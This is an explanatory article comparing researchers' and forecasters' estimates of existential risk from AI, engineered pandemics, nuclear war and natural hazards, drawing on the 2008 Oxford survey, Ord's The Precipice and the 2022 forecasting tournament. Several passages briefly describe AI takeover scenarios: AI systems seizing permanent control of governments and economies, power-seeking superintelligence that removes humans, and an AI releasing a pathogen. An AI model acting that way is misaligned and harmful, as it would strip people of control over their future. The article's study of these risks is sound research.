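# How much of existential risk comes from AI? What surveys of risk researchers say about AI, biological and other sources

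## What does it mean to say that AI accounts for a share of existential risk?

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors in a condition from which they can never recover. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. Since 2008, researchers have asked one another, and later panels of forecasters, how likely artificial intelligence, engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and several other sources are to cause one. We can compare the answers to see whether respondents think AI poses more risk than biology, than any other single source, or than all other sources combined.

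Most estimates from risk researchers since 2020 rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Whether AI accounts for more risk than all other causes combined depends on who answers and how the question is worded. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6 and the chance of one from AI at 1 in 10, which is well over half of the total. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, conducted in May and June 2026, about disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such disasters to AI if the technology advances rapidly by 2030, and roughly 30% if it advances slowly.

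### Three kinds of disaster

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines it as the risk of either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent, drastic loss of that life's potential. The paper describes three classes of existential risk besides extinction. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it. In "flawed realization", humanity reaches it, but in a dismal and irreparable form. In "subsequent ruination", things go well at first, but later developments permanently ruin them. Ord lists three outcomes: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

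An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Suppose AI systems come to control governments, armies and the economy, and people live on in good health but can never take those decisions back. This permanent human disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord on a gradual version, a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future" in which people hand over an ever larger share of power. A pathogen or an asteroid has no obvious way of causing the same outcome, so AI can account for a larger share of existential risk when the definition includes disempowerment than when it counts only deaths.

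Extinction means the death of all humans, though surveys sometimes use a slightly looser definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. Some official definitions of existential risk are narrower than Bostrom's. The U.S. Code (2022) defines "existential risk" as only the potential for human extinction, so an American agency that followed the statute literally would not count permanent disempowerment.

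Unless a survey defines it otherwise, a global catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of living people within five years, which would be over 800 million people today. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history meets this definition. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5%.

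Other writers define catastrophe differently. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) defines global catastrophe as the collapse of modern global civilisation. An expert study from MIT in June 2026 set a much lower bar. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. COVID-19 exceeded that death threshold several times over. A probability of "catastrophe" from the MIT study therefore describes a very different outcome from one in the XPT, even though both use the same word.

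| Imagined event | Existential catastrophe | Extinction | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take permanent control and people live on | Yes | No | No |
| A nuclear war kills a third of humanity and the survivors rebuild | No | No | Yes |
| A pandemic on the scale of 1918 | No | No | No |

Philosophers care about the difference between the first row and the third because of an argument by Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills 100%. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is the larger one. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the 100% war also prevents all later generations from existing. Someone who accepts this will want to know how existential risk in particular is divided among its sources,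 which a survey about 10% death tolls does not measure.

### The sources researchers distinguish

Most lists of existential risks now include AI, engineered pandemics, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and a catch-all for unforeseen technologies. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews nearly all of these and examines how each could kill everyone.

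Natural hazards are the best measured. Astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, and Ord puts the chance that one hits Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. One team used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the extinction risk from all natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. That limit may be too low for modern humans, who depend on power grids and global food trade as early humans did not.

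Nuclear war would do the most harm through soot from burning cities, which could dim the sun for years and ruin harvests. One group of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people. Another group expects less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and has a similar view of natural pandemics. Ord judges the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low, but other researchers reply that nobody has studied the worst cases properly.

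An engineered pandemic starts with a deliberately modified pathogen, released on purpose or by accident. Researchers differ widely on how dangerous such pandemics are. Two biosecurity scholars called human extinction from such a pathogen extremely unlikely but did not rule it out, while Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports three ways AI could lead to catastrophe, which are more destructive warfare, faster development of other dangerous technologies such as bioscience, and loss of control over a system that can out-plan people. Only the third is specific to AI. The other two also involve weapons or pathogens, so anyone calculating AI's share of the risk has to decide whether to count them under AI. Even a single author's category can be unclear. Ord's table includes "unaligned artificial intelligence", and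 *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists several things this might or might not cover, among them an AI system that faithfully serves a malicious owner and one that destabilises nuclear deterrence as a side effect.

The lists of risks have changed over time. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked about two kinds of nanotechnology disaster but not about climate change or asteroids, which some respondents wrote in. Weapons built by molecular nanotechnology tied with AI for first place. Twelve years later, Ord grouped nanotechnology with hostile aliens and radical scientific experiments under "other" human-made risks. He listed unforeseen risks separately at 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics. Adding up only the named risks leaves out the unforeseen ones, which makes the total smaller and AI's share of it larger.

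### Where the probabilities come from

Nobody has observed human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, so the percentages cannot come from past frequencies and are subjective judgements. Bostrom describes the relevant probability as the credence, or degree of belief, that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the present evidence. In his example, a cave is unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there, even if the cave is in fact empty.

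There is a good deal of evidence for judging some risks, such as asteroids, which astronomers can count. There is much less for AI. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, says that experts fall back on their best guesses, but concedes that these may be the best evidence available. The guesses cover almost the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

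Bostrom points out that even for well-measured risks, the analysis behind a small probability may be wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the probability of some disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, in which case the probability is one in a hundred. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the original figure. The risk from "safe" sources is therefore not quite as low as their models suggest.

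Surveys usually report the median of such judgements, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 50%, the median is 3%, whereas the average is about 13% because of the single answer of 50%. Outliers have little effect on the median, so reporting it alone hides them, and in this field people are often arguing about the outliers. The median also depends on whose answers are included. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blanks and warned that some of them might have meant zero.

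Some evidence favours medians. The institute found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that the group median beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation on 38 short-range XPT questions with known answers. Those questions covered topics such as AI benchmarks and the price of hydrogen, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a median of guesses about the year 2100 is accurate.

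### A share, and what it takes to "exceed"

AI's share is the probability of a catastrophe from AI divided by the probability of one from any source. Take an invented respondent who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10%, of which 4 points come from AI, 3 from engineered pandemics, 1 from nuclear war and 2 from everything else. AI's share is 4 divided by 10, or 40%. (The sum treats the sources as alternatives, so that at most one of them ends humanity.)

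This respondent puts AI above engineered pandemics and every other source in the list. AI therefore has a leading share, meaning a larger part than any other single source. It does not have a majority share, meaning a part larger than all the others together, because the others add up to 6 points. The respondent therefore considers AI the greatest single threat to human survival, but thinks extinction, if it comes, will more probably come from something else.

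AI can exceed *biological* risk without being the largest source of risk. In figures that Hadshar compiled with the institute, the XPT's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, put the probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% from AI, 1.8% from pathogens and 4% from nuclear weapons. The comparison also depends on what counts as "biological". If 1.5 of the invented respondent's 2 leftover points were for natural pandemics, biological risk would total 4.5 points and exceed AI risk, although no single item on the list would.

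The claim that AI accounts for most existential risk is the strongest of these claims and the most sensitive to errors in the estimates. Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If the risk from AI were 1 in 30 instead of 1 in 10, and his other figures stayed the same, AI's share would drop from 60% to about a third, equal to that of engineered pandemics.

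### Who gives the estimates

Most of the estimates come from three kinds of people. The first are risk researchers, who study existential or global catastrophic risks as a subject in their own right, often at an institute founded for the purpose. They include Ord and Bostrom. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a book chapter on ways of estimating existential hazards, mainly addresses this group, which it calls the "Existential Risk Studies community". Risk researchers are the most used to comparing one source of risk with another, though few of them can be specialists in all of virology, nuclear strategy and machine learning.

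Domain experts know one source of risk well, but they may not know much about how it could lead to catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety. Relying on domain experts also makes it harder to calculate each source's share of existential risk, because the estimate for AI may come from AI specialists and the estimate for pandemics from biologists.

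Superforecasters are generalists who earned the name on questions that mostly resolve within about two years, and nobody yet knows whether their skill extends to forecasts about the end of the century. In the XPT, they and the specialists argued for four months and hardly changed each other's minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists remained more pessimistic, most of all about AI.

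The groups overlap socially as well as professionally. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage quoted in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Existential risk is a prominent cause in that movement. Surveys also differ in whom they count as experts. The two-thirds figure from 2026 came from AI experts, so it reflects how specialists in one source of risk judge that source against all the others.

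## How did researchers divide the risk before 2022?

Before 2022, only one survey and a few individual estimates showed how researchers divided existential risk among its sources. In the survey, participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford, held from 17 to 20 July 2008, gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote up the results in five pages, called the survey informal. They plotted the individual answers but did not say how many people had answered or what fields they worked in.

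### A tie for first place in 2008

| Disaster before 2100 (median estimate) | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made by molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
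| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

AI ties for first as a cause of extinction with weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, a still hypothetical way of building things atom by atom. AI makes up about 26% of the overall 19% risk. The individual rows sum to 17.6%, or 16.6% without double-counting nuclear wars, which are also included in the row for all wars. AI's share of the smaller sum is 30%, still far from a majority. AI falls to second if nanotechnology weapons and accidents are combined, since together they come to 5.5%. The risk from AI is clearly higher than biological risk, because the two kinds of pandemic together come to only 2.05%.

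The order nearly reverses at lower death tolls. For a million deaths AI comes seventh out of eight, at 10%, against 30% for an engineered pandemic and 60% for a natural one. For a billion deaths an engineered pandemic still leads AI by 10% to 5%. AI reaches the top only at extinction, because its median stays at 5% when the threshold rises from a billion deaths to everyone. Over the same step the median for an engineered pandemic falls from 10% to 2%, and the one for nuclear wars from 10% to 1%. The typical respondent seems to have thought that an AI which killed a billion people would probably go on to kill the rest, while a virus or a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. (This is a rough reading, since the medians in two columns may belong to different people.)

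Some of the differences come from the questionnaire, which covered total deaths from AI but only deaths in the single biggest pandemic. Several engineered outbreaks that killed a million people between them would not have counted. Sandberg and Bostrom also suspected unpacking bias, the tendency to give a category more probability when its parts are listed separately. War and nuclear terrorism had three rows, nanotechnology had two and AI had one, so this bias would tend to lower AI's share.

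The respondents' advice to policymakers did not follow their own ranking of the risks. Several argued for nuclear disarmament or at least smaller arsenals, and respondents showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. They disagreed about whether to pursue AI and nanotechnology. Some would have avoided funding the research, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would develop the technologies first.

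### A range from zero to ten per cent

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), written for the Global Challenges Foundation, was the next attempt to estimate the whole list of risks. It estimated the chance of an "infinite impact" within 100 years, or 200 years for climate change. An infinite impact means that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. This is close to the definition of an existential catastrophe, but it seems to leave out a future in which AI systems hold power permanently and people live on in comfort.

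They gave a range of 0 to 10% for AI and a single figure for synthetic biology, which later compilers report differently. Michael Aird's 2020 public database of existential risk estimates lists it as 0.0001%, the same as its entry for natural pandemics, so the figure may be a copying error. Bridget Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 0.01% for biological risk as a whole. The top of the AI range is at least a thousand times either figure.

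Pamlin and Armstrong tried to assemble these probabilities from existing estimates rather than from a survey. They called the numbers placeholders and hoped to replace them later with results from expert elicitation and simulations. They chose the twelve risks by reviewing the literature and the priorities of leading organisations, then discussed the selection at two workshops, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with people from finance in London.

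Their estimate for AI is a range that starts at zero. No other risk on their chart has more than a 0.1% chance of infinite impact, and the others together come to less than 1%. AI's share of the total could therefore be anything from zero, at the bottom of its range, to over nine-tenths at the top.

Pamlin and Armstrong also estimated the chance of reaching an "infinite threshold", an event large enough to start a chain that could end in an infinite impact. For the other risks, the threshold figures go up to 5%, while the figures for infinite impact stop at 0.1%. For AI, both ranges are 0 to 10%. They reasoned that an extremely intelligent system would probably try to strengthen itself and gather resources whatever its first goals were, and that if those goals left out human survival, it would build a world without humans. They concluded that AI was more likely to cause extinction than lesser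 harm, and thought it was the only risk for which this was true. The Oxford medians from 2008 show the same pattern.

Armstrong's own view seems to have been more pessimistic than the range. In a 2014 interview recorded by Aird, he put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at between a third and a half, and said the number "fluctuates a lot". It is unclear whether he meant only extinction. Even the lower figure fits within a 10% ceiling only if such AI has less than about a 30% chance of arriving within the century.

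### Ord's majority for AI

Ord's table in *The Precipice* is more useful here because one person estimated every row and the total. Its figures are for existential catastrophe within a century. The last column below adds the nearest median from the 2008 survey, which asked about extinction by 2100.

| Source | Ord's estimate | In per cent | Nearest 2008 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | 5% |
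| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 2% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | not asked |
| Other human-made risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 2% | 5.5% (nanotechnology, two rows) |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | not asked |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | not asked |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
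| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | not asked |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | not asked |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | not asked |
| All sources | 1 in 6 | 16.7% | 19% |

AI's 10% is 60% of the stated total of 16.7%. However, the rows add up to 19.0%, and AI's share of that sum is about 53%.

The two totals differ partly because humanity can lose its future only once, so the separate probabilities overlap. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping them all is the product of the chances of escaping each: 0.9 for AI, 0.967 for engineered pandemics, 0.967 for unforeseen risks, 0.98 for the "other" group, and about 0.997 for everything else. This comes to 82.2%, leaving a 17.8% chance of catastrophe, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6.

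AI has only a narrow majority when the rows are added up, with 10 points against 9 for all the other sources together. Much of that 9 comes from the two catch-all rows. If Ord had answered a questionnaire that covered only AI, pandemics and nuclear war, AI's share would have been 74%.

Ord says his estimates could be off by a factor of three either way, so the risk from engineered pandemics could be as large as the risk from AI. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. He was also surprised by Ord's high estimates for the catch-all categories. Ord rates the "other" category, which includes dystopian scenarios and contamination by microbes from other planets, as 20 times riskier than nuclear war.

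### How Ord reached the numbers

Ord's 10% figure for AI is the product of two guesses. In an interview that Aird quotes, he put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future at about 20%. He based the 50% on typical expert opinion on AI, and noted that the public gave much the same answer in surveys. For the 20%, he pointed out that the researchers trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful.

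Ord explained his 0.1% estimate for nuclear war in the same way, as a 5% chance of a full-scale war in the next century times a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential. The estimate was lower than he had expected before he researched the book.

Researchers can come closer to measuring the risk from natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated an upper limit from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species in any given year, the chance of surviving that long would be about e^(−200,000/14,000), or less than one in a million. The true annual risk is therefore almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000. The survival of the genus *Homo* gives a tighter limit of about 1 in 8,700 per century, which is close to the 1 in 10,000 that Ord gives for all natural risks except pandemics.

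Critics have questioned the reasoning behind Ord's AI figure. Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) summed it up as "A hunch, a survey of hunches, and some speculation." *A Critique of The Precipice*, which four participants wrote for a competition in constructive criticism, is friendlier about the book but similarly doubtful about the method. The four understood Ord to have combined intuition and general knowledge with expert opinion on each risk. They doubted that such judgements are reliable for unprecedented events decades away, and disagreed about whether publishing the numbers was better than publishing none.

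The description is fair. Ord himself wrote that readers should not take the numbers to be completely objective, and that their purpose was to show the right order of magnitude. Writing the AI figure as a product makes it easy to see how each guess affects AI's share. Someone who accepts the rest of the table but thinks the chance of losing control is 5% instead of 20% gets an AI risk of 2.5%. AI's share then falls to about 22% of the summed rows, and engineered pandemics overtake it. If someone instead keeps the 20% but regards the arrival of such AI this century as nearly certain, the AI risk is 20% and its share is 69%.

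Ord argued in the book that a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 100 is not far from his own position, because it takes relatively little evidence to move from one figure to the other and either would make AI a global priority. The difference may not matter much for deciding whether to act, but it greatly changes how the total risk is divided. With AI at 1 in 100 and everything else unchanged, AI's share is only 10%.

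Ord also assumed in his estimates that people would come to take these risks seriously and make substantial efforts to reduce them. If people carried on as usual, he thought the total risk would be about twice as high, or 1 in 3.

### Directions without new numbers

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed four of the risks. He didn't give new probabilities because he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. He judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, but saw no clear overall trend for pandemics or AI despite many changes in both.

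Climate risk had fallen because the worst cases had become less likely. Emissions were on track to land between the two lowest of the four standard scenarios. Climate scientists had also narrowed their likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. On the nuclear side, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last major nuclear arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire. A donor that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had also withdrawn.

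None of this changes AI's share much, because the share depends almost entirely on the estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows. If the risk from nuclear war had tripled since 2020, AI's share of the summed rows would be about half a percentage point lower.

On pandemics, Ord weighed the weak performance of health institutions during COVID-19 against the arrival of several vaccines within a year. He also worried that language models would help more people make dangerous pathogens. On AI, he saw competition between the largest technology companies as a bad sign and new interest from governments as a good one. He saw both good and bad in the shift from game-playing systems to language models. Language models had absorbed a great deal about human values from their training text, and they were not agents by nature, so the threat he had focused on in the book did not directly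 apply to them. But he expected that people would be able to turn them into powerful agents. Developers have since done so, which makes the original non-agentic nature of language models less reassuring now than when he gave the talk.

### Much lower totals, with AI still ahead

Other researchers gave far lower figures. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded the charity pledge Giving What We Can with Ord, put existential risk this century at 1%, according to Aird. That is a tenth of what Ord assigns to AI alone. MacAskill's figure is only a total, so AI could account for nearly all of that 1% or hardly any of it.

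In a 2020 critical review of Ord's *The Precipice*, James Fodor put existential risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 0.05%, and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. Both are a small fraction of Ord's figures, but Fodor cut the pandemic figure much more. Ord put the risk from AI at three times the risk from engineered pandemics, while Fodor's estimates put it at 250 times. The comparison is rough, since Fodor's AI figure covers a single pathway and his pandemic figure covers only extinction. Fodor said that nobody should take the numbers very seriously, and other researchers disputed his inputs. Still, his estimates show that someone can think Ord far too pessimistic and give AI a larger lead over biology than Ord does.

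Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, divided the risk using predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus, supplemented by personal guesses. AI's relative importance was about the same as in Ord's table, while synthetic biology's was about a third of what it was there. AI would then lead synthetic biology by roughly ten to one. The choice of average makes a large difference to the Metaculus forecasts. In July 2019, the site's median for human extinction by 2100 was 1% and its mean was 8%.

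Most of the AI figures in Aird's database cannot be converted into a share of total existential risk, because the people who gave them estimated only the risk from AI. Among AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah gave about 5% for one kind of AI catastrophe and Buck Shlegeris gave 50% for AI as a whole. Dividing such a figure by someone else's total would be a mistake. For example, dividing Shlegeris's 50% by Ord's total of 1 in 6 would make AI responsible for 300% of existential risk. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, estimated that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and said he would give all different numbers if asked a second time.

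### What moved between 2008 and 2020

The estimate of overall risk hardly changed between the Oxford survey and Ord's book. Aird converts the survey's 19% by 2100 into about 20% per century, compared with Ord's 17%. The estimate for AI doubled from 5% to 10%, and the estimate for engineered pandemics also rose, from 2% to 3.3%.

AI's growing share came largely at the expense of nanotechnology and war. In 2008 the two nanotechnology categories made up 5.5 points, more than AI. By 2020 nanotechnology was one of several items in a group worth 2 points. The fall may have happened early, since Pamlin and Armstrong already put the risk at 0.01% in 2015, according to Aird's database. Molecular manufacturing had no visible successes comparable to those Ord could cite for AI, such as the program that in 2017 taught itself within four hours to play chess better than any grandmaster.

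War had 4 points in 2008, but the only war row in Ord's table is nuclear war, at 0.1. Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk, or 1.7 points, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another this century. He treated great-power war as something that makes other catastrophes more likely, so its contribution is included in the rows for AI, pandemics and other risks. Part of AI's gain since 2008 could therefore come from this difference in how war was counted.

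The definition also changed, from extinction in 2008 to existential catastrophe in Ord's table, and such differences can change a total considerably. The astronomer Martin Rees, for example, had put the chance of a collapse of civilisation this century at 1 in 2, three times Ord's total. *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020) reports Ord's reply that Rees was including collapses from which humanity might recover, and that Rees would probably put the chance of extinction below 1 in 6.

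The shift from 2008 to 2020 does not show that researchers as a whole changed their minds, because it compares a survey of a roomful of people with one author's estimates. The estimates are also not independent. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the 2008 survey and employed Armstrong in 2015 and Ord in 2020. Pamlin and Armstrong thank Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord for their help. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's figures before giving their own.

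## What did the 2022 forecasting tournament find?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people the same questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural hazards, and had them debate their answers for four months. Among both the experts and the superforecasters, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was higher for AI than for any other named source. The experts' median for AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and the debate did little to close that gap.

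Ord's table was one reason for holding the XPT. The economist Ezra Karger ran the tournament with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that many people were citing Ord's numbers, although they came from one person who was not a specialist in each of the risks. Apart from Ord's numbers, he had found a quick survey from a conference and a few reports on single risks.

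### Who took part

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar and the institute's overview page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reverse these numbers. That must be a mistake, because Hadshar's own table of answers about AI includes 88 superforecasters.

The institute recruited superforecasters with the help of Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. These superforecasters had either earned the label in earlier research or placed at the top of the company's later tournaments. To find experts, the organisers wrote to university departments, research labs and organisations working on existential risk. About 500 people applied, and analysts chose 80 based on their publications and work history. They classed 32 as experts on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. The other 15 were generalists who studied long-run threats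 to humanity, so they were the participants most similar to the risk researchers of the previous two decades.

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who were reachable and willing to take part for four months. He also says AI experts outnumbered the others because the tournament had more questions about AI.

### Four months in four stages

The XPT's organisers spent about six months writing definitions before anyone made a forecast. Karger had found that earlier writers used "risk from AI" for anything from people being annoyed by the technology to human extinction. The organisers gave participants about three pages defining an AI catastrophe, so that everyone would forecast the same event.

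All participants had to estimate the chance of extinction and of a global catastrophe from several sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run. None of the main risk questions covered an existential catastrophe that leaves most people alive, so the AI results are hard to compare with Ord's. Participants also did not separately estimate the risk of extinction from climate change.

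The forecasting ran from June to 31 October 2022 and had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all fields, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, who discussed the questions and revised again.
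4. Each team looked at the forecasts of the other teams and could make final changes.

Participants wrote down the reasons for their forecasts at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. Each team also combined its members' rationales into a shared page that gave the best argument for the team's median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower figures, and the points on which members still disagreed.

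Participants were given background material on AI extinction that listed seven earlier estimates, including four of 5% and Ord's 1 in 10. Some participants may have stayed close to these figures, so the XPT is not a fully independent check on earlier estimates.

### Paying people to forecast the year 2100

The institute set aside money for accuracy bonuses on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Under one common rule, a forecaster's penalty is the square of their error. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance then expects a penalty of 0.09 for answering 10%, and 0.10 for answering either 0% or 20%.

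Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for extinction by 2100, since nobody can collect a bonus if it happens and few people care about a small payment in 78 years if it doesn't. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and the closest predictions earned the reward. Karger and his collaborators had tested the method on short-range questions with 1,500 members of the public. A third got no reward for accuracy, a third were rewarded under a proper scoring rule, and a third were rewarded for predicting the answers of a group of superforecasters. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first.

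On the long-range questions, participants could earn rewards only for their guesses about what other people believed. The widely quoted medians that the institute mainly reports are of participants' own beliefs, which earned no payment. Hadshar lists the incentives as one of the tournament's advantages over ordinary surveys. For the extinction figures this advantage is at best indirect, though having to predict what others think may make people consider the other side's reasons.

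There were also prizes for persuasion. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had been the most useful, and the winners received cash.

### Why nobody debated extinction by pathogen

The institute's funders worried about information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. A participant trying to persuade a team that a pathogen could kill everyone would have to explain how, and the most persuasive explanation might also be the most useful to a terrorist. The organisers therefore left questions about extinction and global catastrophe from pathogens out of the main tournament. They asked them only in surveys before and after it, in which participants didn't discuss their forecasts or give written reasons.

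The final estimates for AI thus came after thousands of words of argument and several rounds of revision, while the estimates for pathogens were quick private answers. Fourteen biological risk experts answered the first survey, by Williams's count, but only seven answered the last one, which supplies the published figures. Eight of the original fourteen were graduate students, and one was a professor.

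Participants did debate smaller biological disasters, including a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. Many teams started from the historical record, most often putting the chance of such a pathogen at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which compounds to about 21% to 24% over the 78 years to 2100. Most forecasters went lower because of vaccines, antibiotics and better general health. Many doubted that states or terrorists would want biological weapons, which are hard to aim, when bombs and bullets were available. Others replied that technology was making pathogens easier to modify, and that someone who wanted to kill everyone would not care about aim.

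These debates also cast some doubt on the experts' extinction estimate. Williams found that the biology experts gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters for mass death from engineered pathogens, but that the two groups' estimates were fairly close for specific routes to it, such as laboratory escapes and attacks with biological weapons. Either one group had not reconciled its overall estimate with its estimates for specific routes, or the experts had another route in mind. Williams suggests this might be an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose.

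### The median estimates

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Which experts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 29 AI experts |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | About a dozen nuclear experts |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | About 1% | 7 biology experts |
| All pathogens, engineered and natural | 0.012% | 1.01% | The same 7 biology experts |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | Experts from all fields |

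AI has the highest estimate of any single source in both columns. The superforecasters put the risk from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear war and more than thirty times the risk from all pathogens combined. The AI experts' estimate for AI is about three times the biology experts' estimate for pathogens. That ratio is nearly the same as in Ord's table, but both estimates are less than a third of his.

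Different people answered each row of the domain-expert column, so it does not show how any one expert or group of experts divides the risk. The groups may also have used the scale differently. If AI researchers tend to give higher numbers than biologists for equally alarming events, or if specialists tend to exaggerate the danger of their own subject to different degrees, the column will distort the comparison. The superforecaster column has less of this problem because mostly the same people filled in every row, though only 73 of the 89 answered the final survey about pathogens.

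The experts' estimate is about 8 times the superforecasters' for AI, 7 times for nuclear war and 84 times for pathogens. In percentage points, though, the gap is widest for AI, at 2.6 points, compared with 1 point for pathogens and half a point for nuclear war. The ratio for pathogens depends on seven people's answers, and a few different answers could have changed it a good deal.

Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for the risk from natural causes other than pathogens, such as asteroid impacts and solar flares. This counts against Karger's earlier idea that experts might be more worried about everything, or worse at handling small probabilities. When the experts had historical data to work from, their estimates were no higher than the superforecasters'.

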